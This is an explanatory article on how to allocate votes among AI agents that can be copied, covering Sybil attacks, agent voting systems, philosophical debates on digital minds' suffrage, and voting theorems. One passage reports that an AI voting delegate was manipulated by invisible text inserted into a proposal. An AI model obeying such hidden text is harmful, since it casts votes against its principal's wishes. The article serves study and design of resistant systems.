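# How to allocate votes among AI agents that can be copied

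## Why one agent, one vote fails when agents can be copied

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as booking, buying, negotiating or writing code. When several agents have to make a decision together, they can vote, and the simplest rule is one vote per agent. The equivalent rule works in human elections because people can't copy themselves. An agent's owner, however, can start more copies of it in seconds for little more than the cost of running them, so under this rule the side that runs the most copies wins.

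A better rule has to count something harder to multiply than agents, such as people, entries in a register, money or computing power. The choice among these can change who wins.

### Where AI agents vote

On 10 July 2026, a consortium of 27 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between AI agents that trade on behalf of people or businesses, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). The GenLayer Foundation leads the project, and its blockchain network already settles questions by a vote among AI models. Operators called validators run different models, which evaluate each case independently, and the network accepts a result if a majority of validators agree. According to GenLayer, anyone can appeal, and a larger set of validators then re-examines the case.

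Other uses are closer to politics or company law. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a body whose members govern a treasury or a piece of software by voting on a blockchain. *DAO-AI* (2025) built an AI voter from more than 3,000 real DAO proposals and found, in simulation, that its decisions aligned strongly with the actual outcomes. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal "AI Stewards" that would learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs for that user. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* gives a critical summary. In October 2026 Ethereum's standards repository added ERC-8436, a draft for recording group decisions by agents, people or contracts, with ballots and appeals. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) notes that it is not an adopted standard.

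Shareholder votes may be the largest case by value. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing its human proxy advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote on $7 trillion of client assets. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* tested a small version of the idea. With the right instructions, an AI adviser agreed with the proxy firm ISS on over 90 percent of 35 real shareholder proposals. A personal delegate also voted as its owner would have, but it changed its vote when the owner added a line of invisible text to the proposal.

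### Instances, copies, forks and principals

The word "agent" can refer to several things that a voting rule might count. An instance is one running process of an AI model, with its own context and memory. A copy is an instance that starts with the same weights (the numbers set in a model by training) and the same state as another instance, so the two are interchangeable at first. A copy becomes a fork if different memory, instructions or further training make it diverge.

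The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) compares principal and agent to the "author" and "actor" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where the actor performs the deed and the author owns it and is bound by it. One principal can have any number of agents. The law has not settled what counts as one agent, and technical definitions tend to leave out the principal. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines an agent by its identifier, keys, declared capabilities, underlying model and degree of autonomy. Two accounts with the same owner and model are two agents under that definition.

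In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many to gain influence meant for many. The developer documentation of the NEAR blockchain describes a DAO that gives every account one vote. One person opens many accounts, each account votes once, and together they outweigh everyone else. Checking that no account votes twice does not prevent this, because the software enforces one vote per account while the members intended one vote per participant. In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur proved that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can hardly ever rule out the attack.

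AI agents make the attack easy. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per known principal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites this as early evidence of fabricated identities. Giving newcomers very little weight slows an attacker but doesn't stop one. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, a new identity starts with a minimum weight and has to earn more through work that others review. *Deliberative Curation* concedes that an attacker with enough identities can still outweigh established members. If a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of a trusted member's, an attacker needs 101 new agents to outvote that member, and creating that many is not hard.

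One agent, one vote also fails when nobody means to exploit it. A firm that runs seven instances because it has seven jobs to do still gets six more votes than a firm that runs one.

### Pooling information and sharing power

Whether a copy deserves a vote depends on what the vote is for. Some votes are meant to pool information so that the group finds the right answer more often than any member would alone. GenLayer cites Condorcet's jury theorem as the basis of its design. In a simple case of the theorem, if five voters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68 percent of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time.

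If seven of the eleven voters are copies that always give the same answer, they form a majority, and the other four votes never affect the result. The group is then right 60 percent of the time, no more often than one of the copies alone. This happens when someone adds six copies of one member to a group of five.

Real copies do not always agree, since models usually produce their output with some randomness, but their errors tend to be correlated. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that reported on synthetic documents. Bara combined the reports as if they were independent and checked how often the resulting range contained the true value. When all the reports came from a single source, going from one report to 32 cut that share from 94 percent to 26 percent, because the range narrowed without any new evidence. This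 overconfidence disappeared when Bara held the number of reports fixed and raised the number of independent sources from 1 to 16. The errors in repeated readings of one source had a correlation of about 0.72.

Bara also gives an exact condition for a report that deserves no extra weight. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports already in, and Z a new report. Then Z adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

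where I stands for the information that Z carries about Θ beyond what R already contains. A copy that repeats its original's report meets the condition exactly. A copy that reads the same document afresh may catch something the first reading missed, so it can add a little, up to a ceiling that the document itself sets. A fork that has consulted other documents may add a great deal. The difficulty for anyone who counts votes is that the reports alone do not, in general, reveal which of these cases applies. Two identical reports may come from one source or from two, and Bara proves that no method restricted to the text of the reports can always tell the difference.

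Other votes share power. When the members of a DAO want to spend its treasury on different things, there may be no right answer to discover, and the vote settles whose wishes prevail. What matters then is whose interests an agent carries. Seven instances that follow one principal's instructions carry one set of interests and have a claim to one principal's share, however much the seven have read. A well-informed fork can therefore deserve weight in a vote of the pooling kind and none of its own in a vote over power. (If agents have interests of their own, a copy might have a claim that its principal's share does not cover. That is a question for moral philosophy.)

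The opposite mismatch also occurs. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80 percent of proxy votes. Every shareholder would keep the votes that company law attaches to their shares, but the three systems would decide how to cast those proxy votes. A phrase that fooled one system would change all of its clients' votes at once.

People can disagree about which purpose a given vote serves. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models a DAO vote purely as a way to pool judgments: elected representatives with no preference about the outcome judge whether a proposal is good, and those who put in more effort are better informed and attract more delegated votes. Under those assumptions, it makes sense to give more weight to voters who know more. Members who stand to gain or lose from the proposal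 might disagree that pooling judgments is the vote's only purpose.

### One decision under five counts

In this example, five people have AI agents that vote as instructed. Ada, Ben and Eli are for a proposal; Cai and Dee are against it. Dee runs seven copies of one agent, and the others run one agent each. Cai holds 60 tokens and everyone else holds 10. Eli's agent uses 20 units of computing power, Dee's seven use 14 in total, and the other three agents use 2 each. One of the counts below gives each registered identity one vote and requires a bond (a deposit) of 10 tokens per registration, so Cai can afford six.

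| What earns a vote | Ada (Yes) | Ben (Yes) | Eli (Yes) | Cai (No) | Dee (No) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | No, 8–3 |
| Each person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, 3–2 |
| Each token | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 10 | No, 70–30 |
| Each unit of compute | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 14 | Yes, 24–16 |
| Each identity with a 10-token bond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | No, 7–3 |

Everyone votes the same way in every row. Dee's copies decide the count of agents, Cai's money decides both counts that involve tokens, and Eli's hardware decides the count of compute. If Eli's agent were as small as Ada's, Eli's side would lose the compute count 16–6.

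Dee could have won with fewer than seven copies. With one agent each, Yes leads 3–2, and two extra instances are enough to make it 4–3 for No. The other side could make copies too. If everyone kept copying until their computing power ran out, at 2 units per instance, Ada, Ben and Cai would still have one agent each, Dee would have seven and Eli ten. Yes would win 12–8, which is the compute result of 24–16 divided by two. Once everyone makes as many copies as they can, one vote per agent allocates votes in proportion to compute.

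The bond has a similar effect. Anyone with 10 more tokens can add one more identity, so each holder can get one vote for every full 10 tokens, even though the rule formally counts identities. A 70–30 split in tokens therefore becomes a 7–3 split in votes.

### The voting bases and four tests for them

A rule's voting basis is what it counts when allocating votes. A rule can give one vote to each principal, meaning whoever is behind the agents, however many they run. It can give one vote to each verified person, which requires proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to one human who has no other account in the system. The slides for *DAWO voting* (2026), a talk on online self-governance, describe proof of personhood as the missing foundation for one person, one vote. A rule can also give one vote to each registered identity, often in return for a fee or a bond, or allocate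 votes by stake (the tokens or money someone holds or locks up) or by compute (processing power). Other rules keep agents as the voters but make copies share one vote or discount each vote according to its similarity to others. If Dee's copies each had a seventh of a vote, Yes would again win 3–2.

In the example, each principal is a different person, but one person can control more than one principal. If Dee owned a company that ran four of the seven copies, Dee and the company would count as two principals against the proposal instead of one, and the vote would be tied at 3–3.

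One of four tests for comparing these bases is whether a rule is split-proof, meaning that nobody gains votes by dividing into several identities. One vote per agent fails this test. Quadratic voting also fails unless something else prevents extra accounts, because the number of votes is the square root of what a voter commits. Cai's 60 tokens give about 7.7 votes in one account and about 19 when split evenly among six.

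A rule is merge-proof if nobody gains votes by pooling several identities into one. Minimum deposits tend to fail this test. GenLayer requires each validator to lock at least 42,000 GEN tokens, so two people with 21,000 each have to pool their tokens to fund one. Rules that fail push small holders into pools, which someone has to run. One vote per token passes both tests, since Cai's 60 tokens give 60 votes however many identities hold them.

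It may still fail the next test, which is whether the rule treats as equals those who should be equal. Giving Cai six times as many votes as Ada is reasonable if the five are investors dividing a fund in proportion to what they put in, but hard to defend if they are neighbours deciding on something that affects them all alike. In a vote that pools information, independent pieces of evidence should count equally, and neither token counts nor headcounts measure those well. Equal votes can also hide differences in how capable the agents are. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees. People with the stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker one did not notice. The owner of an agent that votes poorly on their behalf might not notice either.

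The remaining test is how expensive it is to check what a rule counts, and how much privacy voters lose in the process. Anyone can read token balances on the ledger. Compute is harder to check, because someone has to inspect the machines or make them demonstrate their power. Checking that voters are unique people takes up the voters' time. *DAWO voting* describes Encointer, whose members in Zurich meet in person at set times, and Idena, whose users go online at the same time and solve puzzles within two minutes. Counting principals requires a record of which principal each agent represents, and whoever keeps that record may be able to work out how each principal voted.

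Cheaper checks are easier to attack. NEAR warns that token weighting and fees raise the price of a Sybil attack without showing that accounts belong to different people, and it advises designers to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend on enough accounts to profit. In the example, Cai needs two extra instances to overturn the 3–2 majority under one vote per agent. Under the bond, Cai must put up 20 more tokens, and gets them back after the vote if the bond is refundable.

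## Philosophical arguments about how many votes a copyable mind should have

Dee's seven copies can claim only one vote between them, because they all act for Dee. Deciding how many votes copies should get is harder if some digital minds (minds that run on computers) have experiences and interests of their own. No one has shown that any existing AI system does. Several philosophers and lawyers have supposed that future systems will, and have asked what happens to equal suffrage when one voter can become a thousand in a day.

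### The right to vote and the right to copy

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, law professor Ryan Calo (2015) imagines an AI that announces it is self-aware, a claim nobody can discredit. The AI claims a right to copy itself, because copying is the only way it knows to reproduce and the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Its copies then expect to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually they ask for the vote. Beings that can copy themselves indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government if they had both the right to copy themselves and the right to vote. Calo calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox" and asks which right to take away, but leaves the question open.

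Calo doubted in 2015 that such a machine was close, and meant the paradox partly as a criticism of other scholars, who had picked one manageable question about conscious machines, such as whether people may switch one off, and ignored the rest. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo asked about an AI that makes 10 million versions of itself every second, and whether an AI that starts life with an adult's consciousness would have to wait 35 years to run for president. Age limits, like equal votes, are based on the assumption that people are born and grow up at the usual human pace.

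The paradox involves four claims: every adult person has one equal vote, each copy is a separate person, people may reproduce as they like, and nobody may buy a majority. Any three can hold together, but all four can't once copies are cheap. Hardly anyone wants to drop the last claim, so each proposal below weakens one of the others.

Two years before Calo's article, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked readers of the forum Less Wrong a broader question. *Ideas wanted* is about "ems", human minds emulated in software, whose economy Robin Hanson had described. Armstrong listed claimed merits of democracy, including legitimacy, equality, stability and open competition between ideas, and asked which could survive in a world of copies and which should. The replies include early versions of most answers philosophers have considered since. A few replies rejected the question.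 One reader argued that equal rights suit humans because humans have similar abilities and needs, but that ems might differ far more.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The argument depends largely on the minds being reliable. Human parents also pass on their politics, but imperfectly, and their children can't vote for 18 years. If a million copies of an AI soon came to disagree with one another at random, their votes would largely cancel out. Someone could avoid this by copying an AI whose goals make no reference to itself ("the dam should be built" rather than "I should be rich"), because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, its copies would all want the same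 thing.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect hardware to be the main limit on the number of digital minds, whose population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Digital minds could then be an enormous supermajority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control taxes, welfare payments and the property system. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* in 2025. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that digital minds would exist by 2050. Many thought that within a decade of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. They also expected the public to disagree deeply about what digital minds are owed. Digital minds would outnumber human voters only if that capacity were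 spread across many of them, because a few vast minds could have as much of it as billions of small ones.

### A voter who divides and merges

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has written since 2015 about "fission-fusion monsters", persons who can divide and merge at will. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) describes one over several days. On Monday it is a single individual with a humanlike mind. On Tuesday it divides into a thousand duplicates, which do different jobs. On Wednesday they merge into one individual who remembers all thousand Tuesdays. On Thursday it divides into a thousand again, but 200 of them lead separate lives and never merge back.

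Schwitzgebel finds fault with both obvious ways of allocating votes to this being. If every duplicate has a full vote, the monster can divide tactically to make sure its favourite candidate wins. If all the duplicates share one vote, the 200 who want lives of their own must accept almost no representation or merge back. Merging might resemble a death sentence for them, because it would end their existence as separate individuals.

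In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) compares this being, the fission-fusion monster, to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which troubles those who want to maximize total welfare because it gains so much from other people's sacrifices that their theory would give it everything. The fission-fusion monster is a problem for those who rely on individual rights, because such rights presuppose stable persons who can be counted.

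A theory of personal identity can make copies harder to count. David Lewis defended the view that a person who will split in two was two people all along, sharing one body until the split. R. A. Briggs and Daniel Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015), combine this view with the aim of maximising total welfare. Someone who will later split many times already counts as many people, so that person's pleasures today count many times over. The paper is about welfare, but if an electoral office applied the same view to votes, someone who will later split into a thousand people would already be entitled to a thousand votes, even though the split has not happened yet and no official could verify it.

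Even the figure of a thousand depends on how AI entities are counted. In *AI and Democracy* (2024), Schwitzgebel asks how to count them when some of their thinking happens on one shared server and the rest in many separate places. Current language models already work somewhat like this, with several processors each handling parts of many conversations at once. Shulman and Bostrom are also unsure whether an exact copy is a new person or a second occurrence of the same one. An electoral office would need a rule for counting AI entities before it could apply any of the voting rules below.

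### A full vote for every instance

The argument for giving every instance a vote is that a duplicate has the same grounds for one as the original, such as having interests, understanding the issues or living under the law. In Schwitzgebel's *New in Draft*, an AI scientist named Shriya duplicates herself. Shriya-1 goes to the laboratory and Shriya-2 stays at home with their newborn. If Shriya-2 has no citizenship or vote, the two are not equals, and people could make duplicates to do the work they hate.

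The same excerpt then gives the objection that a wealthy "Robo-Elon" could make a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections, or the day before a census. If the duplicates can merge again, the scheme takes little more than a few days of computing. Giving each duplicate a vote is one agent, one vote with a better justification, and it fails the split-proof test in the same way.

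One reader of *Ideas wanted* compared the multiplication of copies to an ethnic group outgrowing its neighbours, but a thousand times faster, and observed that the slow version already leads people to kill each other. Democracies do not take votes away from groups with large families, so by the same comparison, a high birth rate alone can't justify taking votes away from copies. A stronger objection is that one person can decide to create a million new voters, pay for them and know in advance how they will vote.

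### One vote shared among the copies

According to Shulman and Bostrom, if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves at will, they would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most voting clones. One possible change is to make creators share their own voting power with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if this would be acceptable for humans, it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

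A reader of *Ideas wanted* had proposed the same rule in 2013. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy splits their voting power with the copy, so the total never changes. As long as copies start out with their original's opinions, the balance between parties shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

In Schwitzgebel's case, the thousand duplicates on Thursday have 0.001 of a vote each. When 800 of them merge, the merged individual has 0.8 of a vote, and the 200 who stay separate have 0.2 between them. The family still has the one vote it had on Monday, so the rule is both split-proof and merge-proof.

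On Thursday evening this seems fair. The 200 have the same memories and opinions as the other 800, so a thousand ballots would record the same opinion a thousand times. Hanson's ems might make copies just to help with a decision. An em that can't decide whom to marry might run a thousand duplicates in a simulation, give them time to think, and follow their advice if 900 agree. The duplicates then cease to exist. It would be odd to give each of them a ballot for helping one person make up their mind.

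The rule looks much worse twenty years later. None of the 200 chose to begin life as a copy, and each has since had their own career, friends and tax bill. Yet each has one thousandth of a human neighbour's vote, and the merged sibling has 800 times as much voting power as any of them. If the 200 settled in a town with 100 human adults, they would be two thirds of its adult residents but hold about 0.2 percent of its votes.

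Bostrom and Shulman offer a reason for treating related instances as a unit. The law holds people responsible for what they did long ago, and two copies may resemble each other more closely than a person resembles their own distant past self. Such copies might therefore share rights and duties, for example in intellectual property. This reasoning fits copies made last week better than it fits two of the 200 after twenty years, when each has had two decades of separate experience since the split.

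Dividing the family's one vote equally among its living members would give the 200 more say, but it would discourage merging and let the copying race continue within the family. The merged individual and the 200 would each have 1/201 of a vote, or about 0.005. This is five times what each of the 200 had before, though a neighbour would still have a whole vote. The 800 would lose nearly all their voting power by merging, so they would wait until after the election. If one of the 200 divided into a thousand, its duplicates would make up 1,000 of the family's 1,200 members and hold about 83 percent of its vote.

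Over time, the sharing rule also turns voting power into an inheritance fixed on the day the rule came into force. If a person and all their copies each copy themselves once a year, after ten years each will hold 1/1,024 of a vote, while the descendants of people who never copied keep full votes.

Another reader of *Ideas wanted* suggested replacing ballots with a composite representative. Each mind would contribute some of its memories, and duplicate memories would count once. A new copy would add nothing, while a fork that had raised a child or lived in poverty would add what it had learned. This suits a vote meant to pool information, but the 200 also want a say over the taxes and laws that apply to them, and their memories don't determine how much say they should have.

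### A vote after a delay or after divergence

A copy could start with no vote and receive a full one later, which would answer the objection that the sharing rule never ends. The 2013 discussion includes a proposal to let new copies vote after a moderate period, once they have diverged from their originals. Children already wait 18 years to vote. A delay would at least stop people from gaining votes by copying themselves before an election and merging afterwards.

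Schwitzgebel thinks 18 years is too long a wait for minds that are already mature and suggests something like seven, a typical wait before immigrants can apply for citizenship. Even so, he expects political chaos after a few election cycles. If one founder's line doubles every year, it has 1,024 members after ten years, but only the eight who existed in year three can vote. After 17 years it has 1,024 voters, because the delay postpones the growth in voters without slowing it.

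It also treats short-lived minds badly. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete obsolete digital minds and replace them with newer editions that earn more on the same hardware. Such minds would be adults from the first day and might run for only a few months. A seven-year wait would exclude them for life, and an owner who wanted no new voters could delete every copy in its sixth year. (Running speed adds a further puzzle about whose seven years should count.)

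Testing directly for divergence seems more principled, since the claim of the 200 rests on what they have become, but the 2013 readers found several problems with it. The proposer thought that copies could too easily game any required percentage of difference. Another reader noted that makers could design ems that never diverge, and that such ems would have an advantage over others. Someone else proposed testing whether a copy had absorbed the wider population's values, and a reply pointed out that a hostile program could learn to imitate a typical citizen. One reader also objected that if a government decides how copies must differ from their originals so that they will vote differently, it might as well set policy itself. A measure of difference could be used to discount votes by degrees instead of granting or refusing them, but copies would have the same reasons to cheat.

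The rules give these results for Schwitzgebel's case, if nobody divides again after Thursday:

| Rule | Family's votes just after the split | Family's votes after 20 years | Each of the 200 after 20 years | Merged individual after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vote per instance | 1,000 | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared vote, shares add up on merging | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| Shared vote, equal among living members | 1 | 1 | about 0.005 | about 0.005 |
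| Full vote after seven years | 1 | 201 | 1 | 1 |

No rule can keep the family at one vote and also give each of the 200 a full vote. If separate adults deserve equal votes, and copying can produce separate adults, then copying increases the number of votes. The choice Bostrom and Shulman describe follows from this, and a delay only postpones it.

### Limits and bonds on copying

The other option is to keep the voting rules unchanged and control how many minds are created. Shulman and Bostrom defend this with a thought experiment about humans. If people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, some would have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, and welfare systems would soon go bankrupt. Societies would respond by restricting reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or to apply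 for a permit under a quota.

A bond of that size would protect the welfare budget much better than it would protect elections. Digital minds will probably cost little to run. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year. If the bond covered a year's energy, someone could create ten voters for the price of that one month of human energy. To deter vote-buying, the bond would have to exceed what a vote is worth to the buyer, whatever the new mind costs to run. Rich people could still pay it, as Cai could in the earlier example, so the number of votes a person controlled would again depend on their wealth.

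Quotas avoid this only if they are strict. Schwitzgebel considers a limit of one division per person per year and finds that the population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. If each mind could make one copy every 20 years and none died, the population would still grow by about 3.5 percent a year, faster than the human population grew at its peak in the 1960s. Schwitzgebel therefore discusses making reproduction about as slow and demanding for AI persons as it is for humans. Existing institutions could then cope, though the AI persons might find the restriction needless.

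Bostrom and Shulman also have reasons for regulation unrelated to elections. A firm or government that creates minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them, and some of those minds could have miserable lives. One reader of *Ideas wanted* objected that a ban on copying would limit how many happy people could ever exist. Another said that a world without copies of themselves would be hell.

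The greatest drawback of limits on copying may be enforcement. A home computer could hold an illegal population, so Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a mind, including private machines. They suggest a digital inspector with full access, which would report any crime and then discard its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. A critic in the 2013 discussion thought licensing copies would end free software and put all hardware under government control. The critic also expected the licences to fail, leaving either a huge majority of copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the state would repress brutally.

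Any such limit on copying also needs a rule for copies made illegally. One reader proposed that an illegal copy should take over its creator's property and legal rights, which would give the creator a strong reason not to make it. Another asked what would happen if someone made 100 copies before the authorities stepped in. If they had to share one minimum income, a hundredth of it might be too little for any of them to live on. Sharing works better for suffrage than for welfare, partly because votes are easier to divide than food.

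### Reserved votes and weighted votes

Humans could also keep a share of power that no number of digital minds could dilute. Shulman and Bostrom examine defences of this privilege. A contractarian might say that humans could claim a larger share if they were much stronger than digital minds when the two sides made their social contract. Shulman and Bostrom think this reasoning comes close to "might makes right". Another defence is that communities may favour their own members, as states now favour citizens over foreigners. But a digital mind that works as an adviser or administrator may belong to the community more fully than a human stranger on another continent. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether the privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, since people have defended many past exclusions in similar terms.

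Bostrom and Shulman's own compromise concerns resources. If 99.99 percent went to digital minds that gain a great deal from them and 0.01 percent to humans, both could do very well, because the total would be so large. The same split of votes would not protect humans, who would lose whenever the digital minds voted against them. Even with a tenth of the votes, matching the share of natural resources and wealth that Bostrom and Shulman suggest humans might keep, they could be outvoted 90 to 10. To be protected, a group needs a majority of the votes, a veto, or rights that ordinary votes can't override. Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would permanently enforce such rights or a constitution.

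Reserving a share of the votes for humans would solve only part of the problem. If humans held half the votes and digital minds the other half, a digital mind that made a million copies of itself could still take over the digital half, so digital minds that never copied themselves would need protection as much as humans do.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, meaning what they stand to gain or lose rather than tokens they have locked up. A reader of *Ideas wanted* similarly remarked that equal votes don't account for how unequally the costs and benefits of a policy fall. This principle explains why the 200 deserve more power than the duplicates who exist for an afternoon to settle a question about marriage, because the 200 will live for decades under the laws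 they vote on.

People could manufacture stakes too. A million copies who will each live for decades have a million times the stake of one, so voting in proportion to stakes would still give each copy a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom describe other possibilities, such as minds designed to have extremely strong preferences or to gain far more than a human from the same resources. Under proportional voting, their makers could increase their own influence by making the minds care more. The law could ignore stakes created to win a vote, but then a mind's voting rights would depend on how and why it was created.

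Vote weights might also reflect doubt about whether an AI is a person. Schwitzgebel considers an AI that has a 15 percent chance of being a person and asks whether it should have 15 percent of a vote. If it is a person, it becomes a second-class citizen, and if it is not, its fractional vote can still do great damage. Anyone can also overcome the discount by making more copies, since seven would outvote a human and a thousand would have 150 votes.

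### The case for the copies

Anyone who proposes giving a copy less than a full vote has to address the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which Bostrom and Shulman themselves put forward. Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman propose it mainly to keep digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste.

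They then allow an exception for copies that result from illegal mass replication. Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment, and these copies might face limits on their political power, to remove the incentive to make them and to contain the consequences. Two identical minds could therefore have different voting power because someone else committed a crime in making one of them. Many countries once restricted the rights of children born outside marriage, partly to discourage their parents, and have since abolished those rules as unfair to the children. An illegal copy could make the same complaint. But the case for deterrence is stronger here, because someone could make a million copies to win an election, which no parent could do by having children. This is a better reason to limit the copies' votes in the next election than to limit them for life.

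The sharing rule could still create the caste that the principle is meant to prevent, even though it does not punish anyone. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant individual might copy itself to meet market demand, producing an enormous exploited underclass, and they do not think the copies' consent would reliably protect them. Under the sharing rule, a million workers descended from one such individual would share a single vote, while each of their employers would have a full vote.

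Full votes might not help these workers much either. A maker who can design a mind to accept any wage can probably also design it to vote as the maker likes, and a million full votes would then strengthen the person who exploits them. Every instance could also have a right not to be tortured, deleted on a whim or put to work without consent, and even a million copies with those rights would not shift an election. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an analogue of child protection services to look inside computers for abuse. But the people who vote on the inspectors' budget may be the ones who profit from the copies' work.

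Schwitzgebel would rather avoid part of the dilemma. He and Mara Garza have proposed that nobody should create an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve moral consideration similar to a human's. Developers would either stop well short of personhood or wait until they could build minds that everyone ought to recognise as persons. Schwitzgebel concedes that this might forbid some of the most advanced projects, and that the major companies and governments are unlikely to all agree to it. The policy also addresses only doubt about an AI's moral status, so a mind that everyone recognised as a person could still divide into a thousand just before an election.

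## Theorems on voting when identities are free

Shared votes, waiting periods and limits on copying all require someone to know which agents are copies of each other, and online, often nobody does. Computer scientists and economists have proved several theorems about what a group can still decide without that knowledge. Most are discouraging, and the more hopeful ones add an assumption, such as a price on extra ballots or a limit on the share of fake voters.

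### Telling identities apart without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) distinguishes entities, such as the computers in a file-sharing network, from identities, the names under which they send messages. An honest entity presents one identity, and a dishonest one may present many. To decide which identities to accept, a participant can rely on a trusted agency, on its own tests or on the word of other participants. Douceur assumes there is no such agency and examines the other two methods. The model's other assumptions favor the honest entities, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network or steal another's identity.

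The only direct evidence that two identities belong to different entities is that they completed a task one entity could not have done alone. The task can use up bandwidth, storage or computing power. In the computing version, the tester sends each identity a different random number y. The identity must find numbers x and z such that a hash of x, y and z strung together ends in a given number of zeros. A hash is a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards, so the identity can find x and z only by trial and error. Each extra binary zero doubles the work, while checking an answer takes a single step.

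Such a test measures resources, which some entities have more of than others. If the weakest honest computer has to be able to pass, a computer ten times as powerful can pass ten times. If Eli's agent has ten times the computing power of Ada's, it could pose as ten agents like Ada's.

The tenfold figure assumes that everyone takes the test at once. If the tester checks one identity on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same computer can pass on both days under different names, and so on indefinitely. Idena has people solve puzzles simultaneously for the same reason. Storage tests are a partial exception to the need for simultaneous testing. A tester can give each identity data to store and keep asking for random excerpts, which would eventually expose an attacker who had deleted one identity's data to make room for another's. But this only works if the data fills most of each participant's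 disk, which leaves little room for useful work.

Participants could instead accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three times the minimum resources can get three identities accepted by passing the tests, and those three can then vouch for a million others. Requiring more vouchers helps only if attackers can't establish that many identities directly.

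Vouching also fails if members test names at different times. Suppose there are 100 honest members and a name needs only ten vouchers. An attacker with one minimal computer can divide the members into ten groups of ten and show each group a different name, one group after another, so that every name gets ten honest vouchers. A system designed to survive when a third of its identities are dishonest would then survive only if fewer than about a thirtieth of the entities behind them were dishonest.

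Douceur concludes that a large system without a central authority needs nearly equal resources for everyone, simultaneous tests of all identities by all participants, and more participants vouching for each identity than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers none of these conditions realistic at scale. They look no more realistic for AI agents, whose owners can rent extra computing power for the length of a test.

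A system can depend on an authority that isn't obvious. Some of the systems Douceur discusses identified members by internet address or by a key built into their hardware, so they depended on whoever handed out the addresses or made the chips. Douceur warned that a change in how internet addresses were assigned could unintentionally undermine such a system. An authority can also certify a fact that doesn't limit how many votes one person controls. A chip maker could truthfully confirm that Dee's seven agents run on seven different machines, and Dee would still have seven votes.

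### Majority rule and the coin toss

If a group can't stop people from voting under several names, it could look for a voting rule that makes extra names useless. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, picture the simplest form of cheating as someone at a computer who keeps refreshing a page and choosing the same option. Let N be the set of voters, P(N) their ballots and f the rule that turns ballots into a result. Voter i adds a set of new names M, all of which cast the same ballot as i. The rule is false-name-proof if, whoever i is and whatever the ballots are,

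f(P(N)) is at least as good for i as f(P(N ∪ M)).

A stronger version, which most of the literature uses, also lets i cast different ballots under the new names.

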